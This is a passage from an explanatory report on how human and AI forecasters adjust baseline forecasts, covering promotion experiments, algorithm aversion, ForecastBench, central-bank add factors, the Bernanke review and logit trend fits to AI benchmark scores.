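The students' median adjustment was only 30%, and a quarter of their adjustments were above 50%. Their median guess before the experiment had also been 50%, so they did not under-adjust because they distrusted the figure they had been given. With a baseline of 200 units, a typical student would have forecast 260 when the best forecast was 300. This under-adjustment still removes most of the baseline's error. The information hurt the students only in comparison with a rule of adding 50% to everything.

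The students seem to have forecast a figure between the baseline and the sales in the previous promotion. When those earlier sales were 10% higher relative to their baseline, the students' forecasts were about 2.7% higher, so they gave the last promotion a weight of roughly 27%. The correct weight was zero, because the experimenters drew a new effect for each promotion from a range of 80 to 120 units.

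Even if each product's effect had been fixed within that range, one past promotion would have been poor evidence of it. The effects would have had a variance of 40²/12, or about 133, while the random noise in sales had a variance of 1,600 in the less noisy series and 6,400 in the others. The best weight on that observation would have been 133/(133 + 1,600), or about 8%, in the less noisy series and 2% in the others.

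Forecasts were also about 10% lower when all four written reasons were unfavourable than when all four were favourable, and students generally seemed to compare the number of favourable reasons with the number of unfavourable ones. Giving students reasons at all made their estimates worse, even when the two numbers were equal.

Blaming the students for this is a little harsh, because in a real company double the usual spending would be fair grounds for expecting a better promotion. Fildes and colleagues reply that nobody had told the students how large the effect of spending was, and that the 50% average may already have included some well-funded campaigns. This is a better argument for a small adjustment than for none. The reasons cannot explain the low median, because favourable and unfavourable ones were equally common and their effects should have roughly cancelled out. The pull of the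 baseline is a better explanation. De Baets and Harvey (2018), in *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations*, found that the biases almost disappeared when the supplied forecast already included the effects of promotions.

Another doubt is that participants may have felt that typing 50% for every product was too easy, or that it meant they weren't taking part. Fildes and colleagues accept this, but point out that company forecasters also change forecasts to justify their roles.

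They repeated the experiment with 30 executives on an MBA course. One group saw a past promotion without written reasons, and the other saw reasons without a past promotion. The median adjustment was 40%, closer to the right figure, and the mean was 49%. But when sales in the past promotion were 10% higher relative to the baseline, the first group's forecasts were nearly 7% higher, so this group relied on the past promotion more heavily than the students had. In the second group, each additional favourable reason raised the forecast by about 3%. These estimates come from about 160 forecasts in each group, so their exact sizes are not very reliable.

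The students did not raise forecasts far enough, whereas company records show that manufacturers' planners raised them about twice as far as they should have. Part of the explanation may be that the field studies covered every kind of period, not just promotions. The students were also under no pressure to please a sales director. To try to make some of them optimistic, the experimenters offered a reward if promotions did unusually well, but this had no significant effect on their forecasts. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people give too much weight to one recent case or a persuasive story than that they adjust too little.

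### People who have seen the model make mistakes

In all of these experiments, participants could mix the supplied forecast with their own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) instead made people choose one or the other. They used "algorithm" to mean any forecasting formula or rule, including an ordinary statistical model.

In the first of five studies, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and predicted, in percentiles, how well real business students had done. A statistical model used the same information about each applicant. One group first saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants together with the true results. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay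 for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. But participants who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it beat the human forecasts. The result was the same in the fourth study, where participants chose between the model and an anonymous participant from the first study, so pride in one's own judgment cannot be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

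The payment rule may have encouraged this somewhat. It rewarded near-perfect forecasts, and the size of a miss made no difference, so a participant who hoped for a few near-perfect forecasts had a reason to risk relying on a person instead of the model. But the rule was the same for everyone in the study, so it alone cannot explain why participants who had seen the model's errors chose the model less often.

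In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016; in print 2018) thought people might mainly dislike being unable to step in when a model looks wrong. Participants in their earlier work had thought that algorithms weighed information consistently but that humans were better at spotting exceptions. In the new study, 288 people predicted the percentile scores of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test. The researchers told them the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then chose between the model's forecasts and their own under one of three rules. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

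| What participants could do with the model | Share who chose it | Average change to its forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it was final | 32% | None |
| Overrule it for 10 of the 20 students | 73% | 10.6 percentiles on those 10 |
| Move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Use it freely | No choice to make | 8.2 percentiles |

Giving people a small amount of control over the model's forecasts more than doubled the share who chose to use it. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by less than half that. People who could not change the model's forecasts made their own without seeing them, and the two sets differed by 18.7 percentiles on average.

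Participants who could alter the model's forecasts also made more accurate forecasts than those who could not. Far more of them used the model, and the people who turned it down were the most likely to make very large errors, so the greater accuracy does not mean that their changes improved on the model. People who moved its forecasts by only 4.7 percentiles could not do much worse than the model.

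The two groups with limited rights changed the model's forecasts by similar total amounts, about 5 percentiles per student when averaged over all 20. But the group that could overrule ten forecasts made fewer, larger changes, and the harm from an uninformed change rises with the square of its size. A limit on size is therefore safer than a limit on number. In a later study in the same paper, a limit on size also led to better long-term accuracy than unlimited freedom. The strictness of the limit hardly affected people's willingness to use the model.

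### When people prefer an algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Their participants made a numerical estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The most important difference is probably that the participants in these experiments had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to use a model before they had seen it perform.

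How participants can respond also matters. Someone who takes advice can move part of the way towards it, while most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to accept or reject a model for a whole series of forecasts. Suppose a person moves 40% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate but only 25% of the way towards another person's. They prefer the algorithm to the other person, but still give the most weight to their own estimate. If the algorithm's estimate deserved a weight of 80%, they are making far too little use of it, as Lim and O'Connor's participants did.

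Logg and colleagues' other results support this reading. People's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who forecast regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Planners and analysts who adjust forecasts for a living are also professionals weighing a model's estimate against their own, and they have usually seen their model fail many times, so they are more likely to resemble the participants who turned against the algorithm.

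The subject of the forecast may also matter, though perhaps more to what people say than to what they do. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on friends over recommendation software for books, films and jokes. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how far the advice persuaded them. They responded mainly to how close the advice was to their first estimate and how confident the adviser was. If people discount advice that is far from their own estimate, a model's forecast will influence them least when it differs most from theirs.

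### Forecasters who can see the market price

ForecastBench is a continuing test of how well AI systems predict real events, with human forecasters for comparison. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, which already have a crowd's probability for each event. Many entrants see this probability before they answer and can use it as a baseline forecast to keep or adjust.

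In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reports an August 2026 test that compared the Brier score of each of 527 entries with that of the market price on the same resolved questions. With so many comparisons, some entries would look better or worse than the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none were better.

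These figures do not fully support the common reading that 442 forecasters worsened a price they had been given, because the scoring used a later price. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that the organisers record the displayed price when they draw up the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. The scoring rule uses the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news. Dominus points this out and finds that, over 3,175 questions, the later price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the earlier one 0.0843. An entrant who copied the displayed price would therefore lose to the market by 0.0076 on average, and over enough questions would count among the significantly worse entries.

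The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, told Dominus that the later price is the appropriate standard because entrants have tools. That is reasonable for judging whether an AI system can beat the market, but the price shown to entrants is a better standard for judging whether adjusting it helped. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored no better than an entrant who had simply copied the price shown, though this count makes no allowance for luck.

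Some of the 442 entries may not have been given a price. Karger and colleagues originally ran language models in seven ways, three of which did not include the price, and Dominus drew the 527 entries from the full set of forecast files, which is much larger than the leaderboard. Many entries are also the same model with different instructions, so the 442 represent far fewer separate forecasters.

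No entry reliably beat the market, but this is less discouraging than it sounds, because an entry could have improved on the price it saw and still failed to beat the later price. An AI system called Cassi came close, as did the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. On 57 resolved questions from July 2024, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market on the due date. That gap would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison tested (p = 0.017), and there is a case for treating it that way, since others had singled out both entries before Dominus ran the tests.

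The superforecasters had also seen the earlier price, and some mentioned it in their explanations. They worked over nine days and spent roughly the second half in groups, where they could read and discuss one another's reasoning. They probably improved on their baseline, although 57 questions is a small sample and most companies could not put that much effort into each forecast.

### Language models as adjusters

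The clearest evidence about language models comes from paired tests in which the organisers gave the same model the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs across 30 runs. ForecastBench scores forecasts as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50.

| Forecast | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
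| Typical model with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The displayed price, unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |

Seeing the price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs. The models did little better without it than someone who always answered 50%. They did much better when they saw it, but would have scored higher still by repeating it. They gave the price a good deal of weight, but their own changes apparently made the forecasts worse. The last row is an estimate for the whole pool of questions, so the gap of about three points between the models and the price is less certain than the gain of about 16 from seeing it.

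These runs use the organisers' own simple set-ups, and the best outside entries do better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on the benchmark. Several of the leading entries stay very close to the market. Two of the top 30 had 67% and 58% of their forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. Dominus warns that this does not prove copying, since a system could reach a similar figure independently.

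The average entry also did best relative to the market on questions where the price was close to 50%. About half of the market questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, which leaves a forecaster little room to improve on it.

Written context did not obviously help models from 2024. Karger and colleagues gave three of them the market price, then repeated the test with summaries of recent news articles added. The table shows the models' Brier scores on 897 market questions.

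| Model | Price only | Price and news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.078 | 0.101 |
| GPT-4o | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.106 | 0.111 |

All three models scored worse when they were given the news. The scoring makes it doubtful that this result is comparable to that of the students who read about celebrity endorsements. Many of the questions had no outcome yet, so the benchmark scored those against the latest market price. A model that moved away from the price for a good reason would have lost points until the market moved the same way. The scores therefore show that the news moved the models' forecasts further from the market, but they are only weak evidence that it made the forecasts less accurate. All three models are also much weaker than current ones.

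*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* describes a system that requires evidence for each revision, which should prevent some arbitrary changes. This requirement would not have stopped the students, who had written reasons for many of their adjustments but did not know how much each reason should change the forecast.

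## Macroeconomic forecasts adjusted by economists

Economists who forecast a whole economy can rarely change one forecast and leave the others alone, as a company planner can with products, because spending, output, wages and prices all affect one another. They use a macroeconomic model, a set of equations that a computer solves together. To adjust a forecast, they typically add a constant, called an add factor, to one of the equations and solve the model again.

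### How an add factor works

Suppose a model has two equations, with amounts in billions of pounds per quarter. Consumer spending C depends on national output Y, and output equals consumer spending plus 200 of other spending:

C = 20 + 0.6Y + k

Y = C + 200

If the add factor, k, is zero, the solution is C = 350 and Y = 550. Last quarter, households spent 4 more than the first equation implied. If the economist running the model expects the same again and sets k to 4, the output forecast rises by 10, to 560. The rise is larger than the add factor because higher spending raises output, which raises spending again. In this model, each unit of k adds 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 units to output.

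The economist may also know of something the equation cannot account for, such as a tax rebate that should increase household spending by 3. Increasing k from 4 to 7 to include this spending raises the output forecast to 567.5.

Carrying last quarter's error forward makes sense only if errors tend to persist. Let ρ be the correlation between the equation's error in one quarter and its error in the next. If the errors average zero and their typical size is stable, the best add factor is ρ times the latest error, and carrying the whole error forward helps only if ρ is above 1/2. This is the earlier rule about the fraction worth keeping, with ρ as the fraction. If ρ is 0.7 and the latest error is 4, the best add factor for next quarter is 2.8. If the error keeps fading at that rate, the best add factor four quarters ahead is about 1.

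A fixed rule for carrying errors forward is part of the baseline, because applying it takes no judgment. If the rule sets k to 4, the baseline for output is 560 and the adjustment for the tax rebate is +7.5. If the baseline were instead the model with no add factor, the same forecast would seem to contain an adjustment of +17.5.

Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also used add factors to record judgments they had already made. Before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, they prepared a forecast in a briefing document called the Greenbook. Faust and Wright (2009), in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, explain that the staff's model files contain add factors that force the model to match the Greenbook.

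### Published forecasts and the models behind them

To test whether adjustments help, researchers need the model's original forecast, which forecasters seldom release. McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained both original and adjusted forecasts from four prominent American forecasters and reported the results in 1990. The data covered 21 variables over about three years. The original forecasts already corrected for recent errors by a fixed rule, which makes them fair baselines.

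Adjusting improved 62% of the 841 forecasts for one quarter ahead. The table gives the share that improved for some of the variables. Gross national product (GNP) is a measure of national output similar to GDP, and the GNP deflator is a broad price index.

| Variable | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead | Eight quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 90% | 77% | 60% |
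| Consumer prices | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Unemployment rate | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| GNP deflator | 59% | 72% | 85% |
| Real GNP | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Change in business inventories | 46% | 40% | 48% |
| Imports | 36% | 28% | 44% |
| All 21 variables | 62% | 57% | 58% |

A few very bad adjustments could still have outweighed these gains, as they did when manufacturers' planners raised forecasts. McNees therefore also compared root mean squared errors. One quarter ahead, the adjusted forecasts had the lower error in 54 of 71 combinations of forecaster and variable.

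The 841 forecasts are weaker evidence than 841 independent forecasts would be. They come from only 11 to 13 quarters, and a surprise in any one quarter would have affected all four forecasters and many of the variables.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from knowing current conditions. The models used quarterly data, but forecasters could look up interest rates at any time. Few reliable current figures existed for imports and inventories, and adjusting tended to make those forecasts worse. McNees suggests that forecasters would do better to leave these variables to the model until the data come out. Corporate profits were an exception, since adjusting improved 74% of the forecasts even though the data arrive late.

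Adjustments helped less at longer horizons for only two of the four forecasters. One forecaster's adjustments improved 68% of forecasts at one quarter and 33% at eight quarters, while another's improved 55% at one quarter and 64% at eight. There were only four to six eight-quarter forecasts per variable, and they covered overlapping periods, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

McNees also checked whether the adjustments were the right size by dividing each adjustment by the baseline's error (the β of Petropoulos and colleagues). The 841 adjustments to one-quarter-ahead forecasts fall into the following groups.

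| Adjustment | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 26% |
| Right direction, too small | 46% |
| Right direction, too large but still helpful | 17% |
| Right direction, so large that it did harm | 11% |

McNees concludes that forecasters adjusted too aggressively, because a smaller adjustment would have been better in 54% of cases. Those cases include every adjustment in the wrong direction. About 62% of the adjustments in the right direction were too small, but forecasters chose the wrong direction often enough that they would have gained by making all their adjustments smaller.

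McNees's regressions support this reading. They estimated the fraction of the adjustment worth keeping for each combination of forecaster and variable. At one quarter ahead, 32 of the 71 estimates were distinguishably below 1 and 13 were distinguishably above it. These counts use a lenient confidence level of 50%, but the imbalance was stronger at 90%. Many of the fractions were close to 1, so these forecasters' adjustments needed much less correction than those of the manufacturers' planners when they raised forecasts.

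McNees also compared four other forecasters who adjusted their models' forecasts with three models whose forecasts were left unadjusted. The adjusted forecasts had errors about 15% smaller on average, though this may reflect better models as much as good judgment. But one purely statistical model forecast unemployment five to eight quarters ahead much better than the adjusted forecasts did. The same model gave the best forecasts of business investment in the early 1980s and the worst later in the decade, so even a clear track record may not last.

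### Experts at the Dutch planning bureau

The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis produces forecasts with a large macroeconomic model, and its experts usually change them before publication. Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser (2011), in *One model and various experts*, re-created the model's own forecasts for 1997 to 2008 and compared them with the experts' published forecasts, which were far more accurate, particularly at short horizons.

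The experts raised the Dutch model's forecasts more often than they lowered them. The model was biased for a range of variables and the experts' forecasts were more often unbiased, so at least part of their contribution was to correct its bias. Their upward adjustments are therefore weaker evidence of optimism than they might be in a company. A fixed correction can also remove a steady bias, so the improvement overstates how much the experts knew about the economy beyond the data. The size of their adjustments also depended on the model's forecast, which suggests that a rule could have reproduced some of them. The larger gain at short horizons is better evidence that the experts had extra information, because recent news matters most there.

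In an earlier study of ten variables, Kranendonk and Franses (2007) found that the experts' changes improved the fit of almost all the forecasts but made little difference to whether the forecasts passed a statistical test of optimality.

*Evaluating CPB's Forecasts* (Franses, 2014) compared the bureau's published forecasts for 1971 to 2007 with autoregressions, which forecast a variable from its own past values. The bureau's forecasts were significantly more accurate for seven of ten variables. But combining the two significantly improved on the bureau's forecasts for four variables, so the autoregressions contained information missing from the bureau's forecasts. Franses suggests that the experts might do better to adjust simple forecasts than those of the bureau's large model. The comparison is not a direct test of this, and experts may be better at adjusting a model whose faults they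 know well.

### The advantage of Federal Reserve staff

The Greenbook has a strong reputation. Faust and Wright recount that Romer and Romer found in 2000 that it was more accurate than surveys of private forecasters. Sims (2002), in *The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process*, interviewed staff at four central banks and found that subjective forecasting by sector specialists was important at all of them. Sims also analysed the Federal Reserve's record and found that its staff generally forecast well, especially on inflation.

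One possible explanation is that the staff knew more about the present. The first official estimate of GDP appears about a month after a quarter ends, so a forecaster in the middle of a quarter has few figures for it. The staff made up for this by copying the official statisticians' methods as monthly data came in, and they could allow for a dock strike or a hurricane. Sims suggested that this effort might account for the Greenbook's good performance.

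Faust and Wright used 145 Greenbooks from March 1980 to December 2000 to test whether the staff's advantage came only from knowing more about the current quarter. They first ran ten statistical methods on the data available when the staff made each forecast, which went up to the previous quarter. Then they added the staff's own estimate of the current quarter and ran the methods again. If the staff's advantage came only from that knowledge, it should have disappeared in the second run. The table shows typical errors (root mean squares) for the staff and for an autoregression, in percentage points at an annual rate.

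| Forecast | Staff | Autoregression | Autoregression given the staff's current-quarter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.81 | 1.09 | – |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.84 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| Inflation, two quarters ahead | 0.91 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Output growth, current quarter | 2.17 | 2.77 | – |
| Output growth, one quarter ahead | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.66 |
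| Output growth, two quarters ahead | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.76 |
| Output growth, four quarters ahead | 2.57 | 2.69 | 2.66 |

For output growth, the staff's error for the current quarter was about a fifth smaller than the autoregression's, but they had little or no advantage in later quarters, even before the model received their estimate. The staff's knowledge helped correct the starting point, as an unreleased AI result would for a benchmark forecast, but a simple rule could forecast the later quarters about as well as they could.

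Combining the forecasts would still have helped a little. Beyond the current quarter, the best combination for growth gave roughly equal weight to the staff's forecast and to the average forecast from many small statistical models. For inflation, the best combination gave nearly all the weight to the staff's forecast.

The staff still forecast inflation better, at least for the GDP deflator, the price index used in the table. Even when Faust and Wright also gave the autoregression the staff's forecasts for the next three quarters, its error four quarters ahead was 1.23, against 1.06 for the staff. Steady bias explains little of the gap, because the staff's errors also varied less than those of any statistical method.

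The result is less clear for consumer prices. The most accurate statistical method, an average of many small models weighted by how well each fitted past data, did slightly better than the staff one to three quarters ahead when given the staff's current-quarter estimate. Two quarters ahead, its error was 1.55, compared with 1.78 for the staff. These differences were not statistically significant, but they make it hard to claim that the staff had a general skill at forecasting inflation. Faust and Wright do not settle whether the advantage they found came from more information or from better use of it.

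Unlike McNees's comparisons, these evaluate the whole Greenbook process, because the Greenbook forecasts were not adjusted versions of the statistical forecasts. The Greenbook also assumed a path for interest rates that the staff did not necessarily expect, which could have made its forecasts look better or worse.

The staff forecast growth less accurately in some later years. Edge, Kiley and Laforte (2009), in *A Comparison of Forecast Performance Between Federal Reserve Staff Forecasts*, compared the staff's forecasts with those of simple statistical models and a theoretical model of the economy. They found that both kinds of model forecast growth considerably better than the staff from the late 1990s to 2001, while the differences for inflation were smaller.

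An earlier study concluded from only 13 observations that the Greenbook's inflation forecasts were no better than a no-change forecast. Faust and Wright closely reproduced that result, finding that the staff's error was 0.96 times that of the no-change forecast. In their full sample, the ratio was 0.73. The 95% confidence interval they calculated for the 13-observation estimate ran from 0.67 to 1.28, so that sample was too small to show whether the staff's error was about a third smaller than the no-change forecast's or about a quarter larger.

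### The pandemic and the inflation of 2021–2023

After 2019 the economy stopped behaving as it had before, which severely tested both models and judgment. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after UK inflation rose far above the 2% target. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), compares the Bank's errors with those of the Consensus forecast, the average of a large panel of outside forecasters. The table shows root mean squared errors one year ahead, in percentage points.

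| Period | Inflation, Bank | Inflation, Consensus | GDP growth, Bank | GDP growth, Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Early 2020 to early 2021 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 12.95 | 12.85 |
| Mid-2021 to late 2023 | 4.60 | 4.67 | 3.75 | 3.90 |

The Bank's typical inflation error was about seven times as large after mid-2021 as before the pandemic, and the outside forecasters did no better. Five other central banks had errors between 3.1 and 5.0 percentage points when forecasting inflation in their own economies. Bernanke attributes most of these errors to global shocks that were very hard to predict, including the pandemic, disrupted supply chains and the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

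The Bank and the outside forecasters also made nearly the same mistakes at the same times, with a correlation of 0.97 between their year-ahead inflation errors. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts whose errors are this closely correlated reduces the typical error by less than 1%. Agreement among experts therefore gave little protection against a shock that none of them foresaw.

Some of the mistakes were errors of judgment. The Treasury Committee's *Bernanke Review of Bank of England Forecasting* (2024) records Bernanke telling members of Parliament that central banks had wrongly expected firms to resolve the supply disruptions fairly quickly. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* argues that the Bank was probably too confident that people would keep expecting low inflation. The Bank's main model also assumed that long-run inflation expectations would stay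 at 2%, which would eventually bring inflation back to that level. Bernanke told the committee that this was a shortcoming of the model, but could not say whether policymakers had relied on it.

At other times, forecasters had useful extra information but could not use it. By convention, the Bank's forecasts follow the government's announced policies. In February 2021 the Bank therefore assumed that the furlough scheme, which supported the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, would end on schedule, although people widely expected the government to extend it. The government soon extended it, and unemployment was lower than the Bank had forecast. Bernanke also partly blames such assumptions for the Bank's November 2022 forecast of a long, mild recession, which never happened.

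None of these comparisons shows whether judgment improved or worsened the models' forecasts. The outside forecasters almost certainly used judgment too, and Bernanke does not compare the Bank's published forecasts with unadjusted ones.

### Patching a poor model with judgment

The Bank's main model, COMPASS, was supposed to organise the whole forecast. In the paper that introduced it, Harrison, Monti and colleagues explain that a suite of other models would fill the gaps in its economics and provide cross-checks. The Bank had used this system since the end of 2011. According to Bernanke, COMPASS had lost much of its role by the time of the review. It had no detailed account of banking or energy, and its forecasts tended to show the economy returning to normal too quickly. Staff no longer used it to predict the effects of interest rates. They relied on other models and a great deal of judgment,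 and used COMPASS mainly to combine the results and keep the accounts consistent.

The members of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, added their own judgments. For example, they had come to believe, partly because of past forecast errors, that high inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied. They changed the forecasts of wages and inflation accordingly, which may well have improved them.

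Judgments accumulated because staff started each quarter from the previous forecast and typically added new judgments to the old ones. If wages keep growing faster than a model's wage equation implies, economists can raise the add factor every quarter and publish a sensible forecast each time without asking why the equation keeps failing. They may then be slow to notice a lasting change in the economy. Bernanke criticizes the Bank for this, warning that its judgments could "paper over problems with the models".

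An add factor that keeps the same sign for years is evidence against the equation. In the two-equation example, if k has averaged 4 over a long period, the constant in the spending equation should probably be 24 instead of 20. With that change, the economists could reserve the add factor for news, and they would have a baseline they could test.

Patching also took time. Staff often had to move results between models by hand, and with a new forecast due every quarter, they had little time left to re-estimate or replace the models. The system made it difficult to produce alternative scenarios or learn from past errors. The Bank's forecasts were about as accurate as other forecasters', so the review is much stronger evidence that patching hinders learning than that it reduces accuracy.

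Bernanke recommended replacing COMPASS or thoroughly rebuilding it. He also recommended that staff report large errors and investigate any variable whose forecast regularly depends more on judgment than on the model. He suggested using alternative scenarios to work out how much of a past error came from judgments and how much from outside assumptions or other causes. In 1990, McNees had similarly urged forecasters and users of their forecasts to track the difference between adjusted and unadjusted figures.

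The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review the day it was published and said the 12 recommendations set a clear direction for its forecasting methods. The Bank had already begun work on its outdated data software. Bernanke advised the Bank to improve its software and models before making major changes to how it uses and publishes forecasts, and warned that this would need extra staff and money.

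Bernanke did not recommend removing judgment from the process. After watching a full forecasting round, he told the Treasury Committee that the policymakers seemed to have added something to the forecast, but he called this a testable hypothesis. To test it, the Bank would need to save the forecast from before the policymakers changed it and compare both versions with the outcome.

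## Fitting a trend to AI benchmark scores

Unlike a company planner or a central bank, someone forecasting an AI benchmark usually has to make the baseline from a handful of record scores. The forecaster lists the records with their dates, converts each percentage to a logit, fits a straight line, extends it to the target date and converts the result back to a percentage. This is mechanical once the forecaster has chosen which scores to count and where to start, but those choices can easily move the forecast by several percentage points.

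### Why forecasters use the logit

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1−p)). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the logit, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. A rising straight line fitted to raw percentages eventually passes 100%. Fitting the line to logits avoids this, because the line flattens as it nears 100% when converted back to percentages.

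There is also a theoretical reason to use it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds a mathematics index on a standard model from educational testing. In that model, the chance that an AI system of ability θ answers question j correctly is

σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))

where σ is the inverse of the logit, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates weak systems from strong ones. Taking the logit leaves aⱼ(θ − bⱼ), which is a straight line in ability. If ability grows at a steady rate, so does the logit. This is exact only for a single question. A benchmark mixes easy and hard ones, so for a whole benchmark the straight line is an approximation.

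### A worked example: SWE-bench Verified in 2025

SWE-bench Verified asks AI systems to fix real bugs in software. A comment in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) puts the record at about 64% when the scenario *AI 2027* appeared in early April 2025, and at 75% in August, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. This example assumes that the dates were 3 April and 7 August, and that a forecaster wanted to predict the record on 31 December.

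| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit on 3 April | ln(0.64/0.36) | 0.58 |
| Logit on 7 August | ln(0.75/0.25) | 1.10 |
| Rise over 126 days | 1.10 − 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Further rise over 146 days | 0.52 × 146/126 | 0.60 |
| Logit on 31 December | 1.10 + 0.60 | 1.70 |
| Score on 31 December | 1/(1 + e^−1.70) | 85% |

The baseline is 85%. A straight line through the percentages themselves would have given 88%.

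Scores ended the year near 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The trend fit was about 5 points too high, and the no-change forecast of 75% was about 5 points too low. *AI 2027* did worse, predicting that the record would reach 85% by the end of August.

A line through two points fits them perfectly, so there is no scatter to calculate an interval from. The forecaster can make a rough interval by varying the pace of improvement. On broad measures, AI progress since 2024 has been between 1.5 and somewhat more than 2 times as fast as before, so a reasonable range for the pace is half to twice the fitted one. That gives a forecast of 80% to 91%, and the outcome was at the bottom of this range.

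### The starting date and the number of points

Epoch AI gives the record at the start of 2025 as 72%. A record cannot fall from 72% to 64%, so the two sources must have counted different things. The higher figure probably includes a system that its developer had announced but not yet released.

A line from 72% on 1 January to 75% on 7 August reaches 77% by the end of the year. Changing the first data point lowers the forecast by 8 percentage points, from about 5 too high to about 3 too low. A forecaster could defend either series, depending on whether the question counts announced results.

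With so few data points, small errors in the scores matter too. If the August record had been 77% instead of 75%, the forecast from the April starting point would have been about 3 percentage points higher. The last score sets the level from which the line continues and also affects its slope.

### Faulty questions

Besides the ceiling that wrong answers in the marking key create, a multiple-choice test has a floor above zero, because guessing earns some marks. Epoch AI corrects for both by rescaling scores before fitting anything. Write g for the score from pure guessing and c for the highest attainable score. The rescaled score is (p − g)/(c − g), and its logit simplifies to

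ln((p − g)/(c − p))

Epoch AI reports analyses that put the share of faulty questions in SWE-bench Verified between 5% and 10%. A ceiling of 90% lowers the forecast for the end of 2025 only from 85% to 83%. It has a larger effect on the forecast for the end of 2026, which, based on the same two scores, falls from 96% to 89%.

Other benchmarks have had much lower ceilings. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 43% of the questions in the first version of its three easier tiers had errors, which put the ceiling at 57%. If a forecaster assumes that 100% is attainable, a score of 50% has a logit of 0 and seems to have 50 points left to rise. With the ceiling set at 57%, the same score has a logit of about 2 and can rise by only 7 points.

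Faulty questions may not explain every plateau. Epoch AI's analyst doubts that they kept SWE-bench Verified scores at 80%, because the estimated error rate is too low, and finds it puzzling that scores did not get closer to 90%.

### Release dates and evaluation dates

Charts usually plot a score at the model's release date, but the score may be published later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, that publication can take much longer, and that it skips some models.

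If an evaluator publishes scores six weeks after a model's release and a question closes on 31 December, only models released by about 19 November can count. A line fitted to release dates should therefore be extended only to that date. In the SWE-bench example, this lowers the forecast from 85% to 82%. No correction is needed if the question also accepts developers' own scores, which are often published on the day of release.

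### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, so its scores stop being informative once systems get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids this problem by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, on one scale with no upper limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models.

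Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting conventional models and another to the record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The index rose by 6 points a year for conventional models and by 14 points a year for reasoning models. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. The table shows the record-setting reasoning models and their distance from the fitted line.

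| Model | Release date | ECI | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | −0.7 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | +1.6 |
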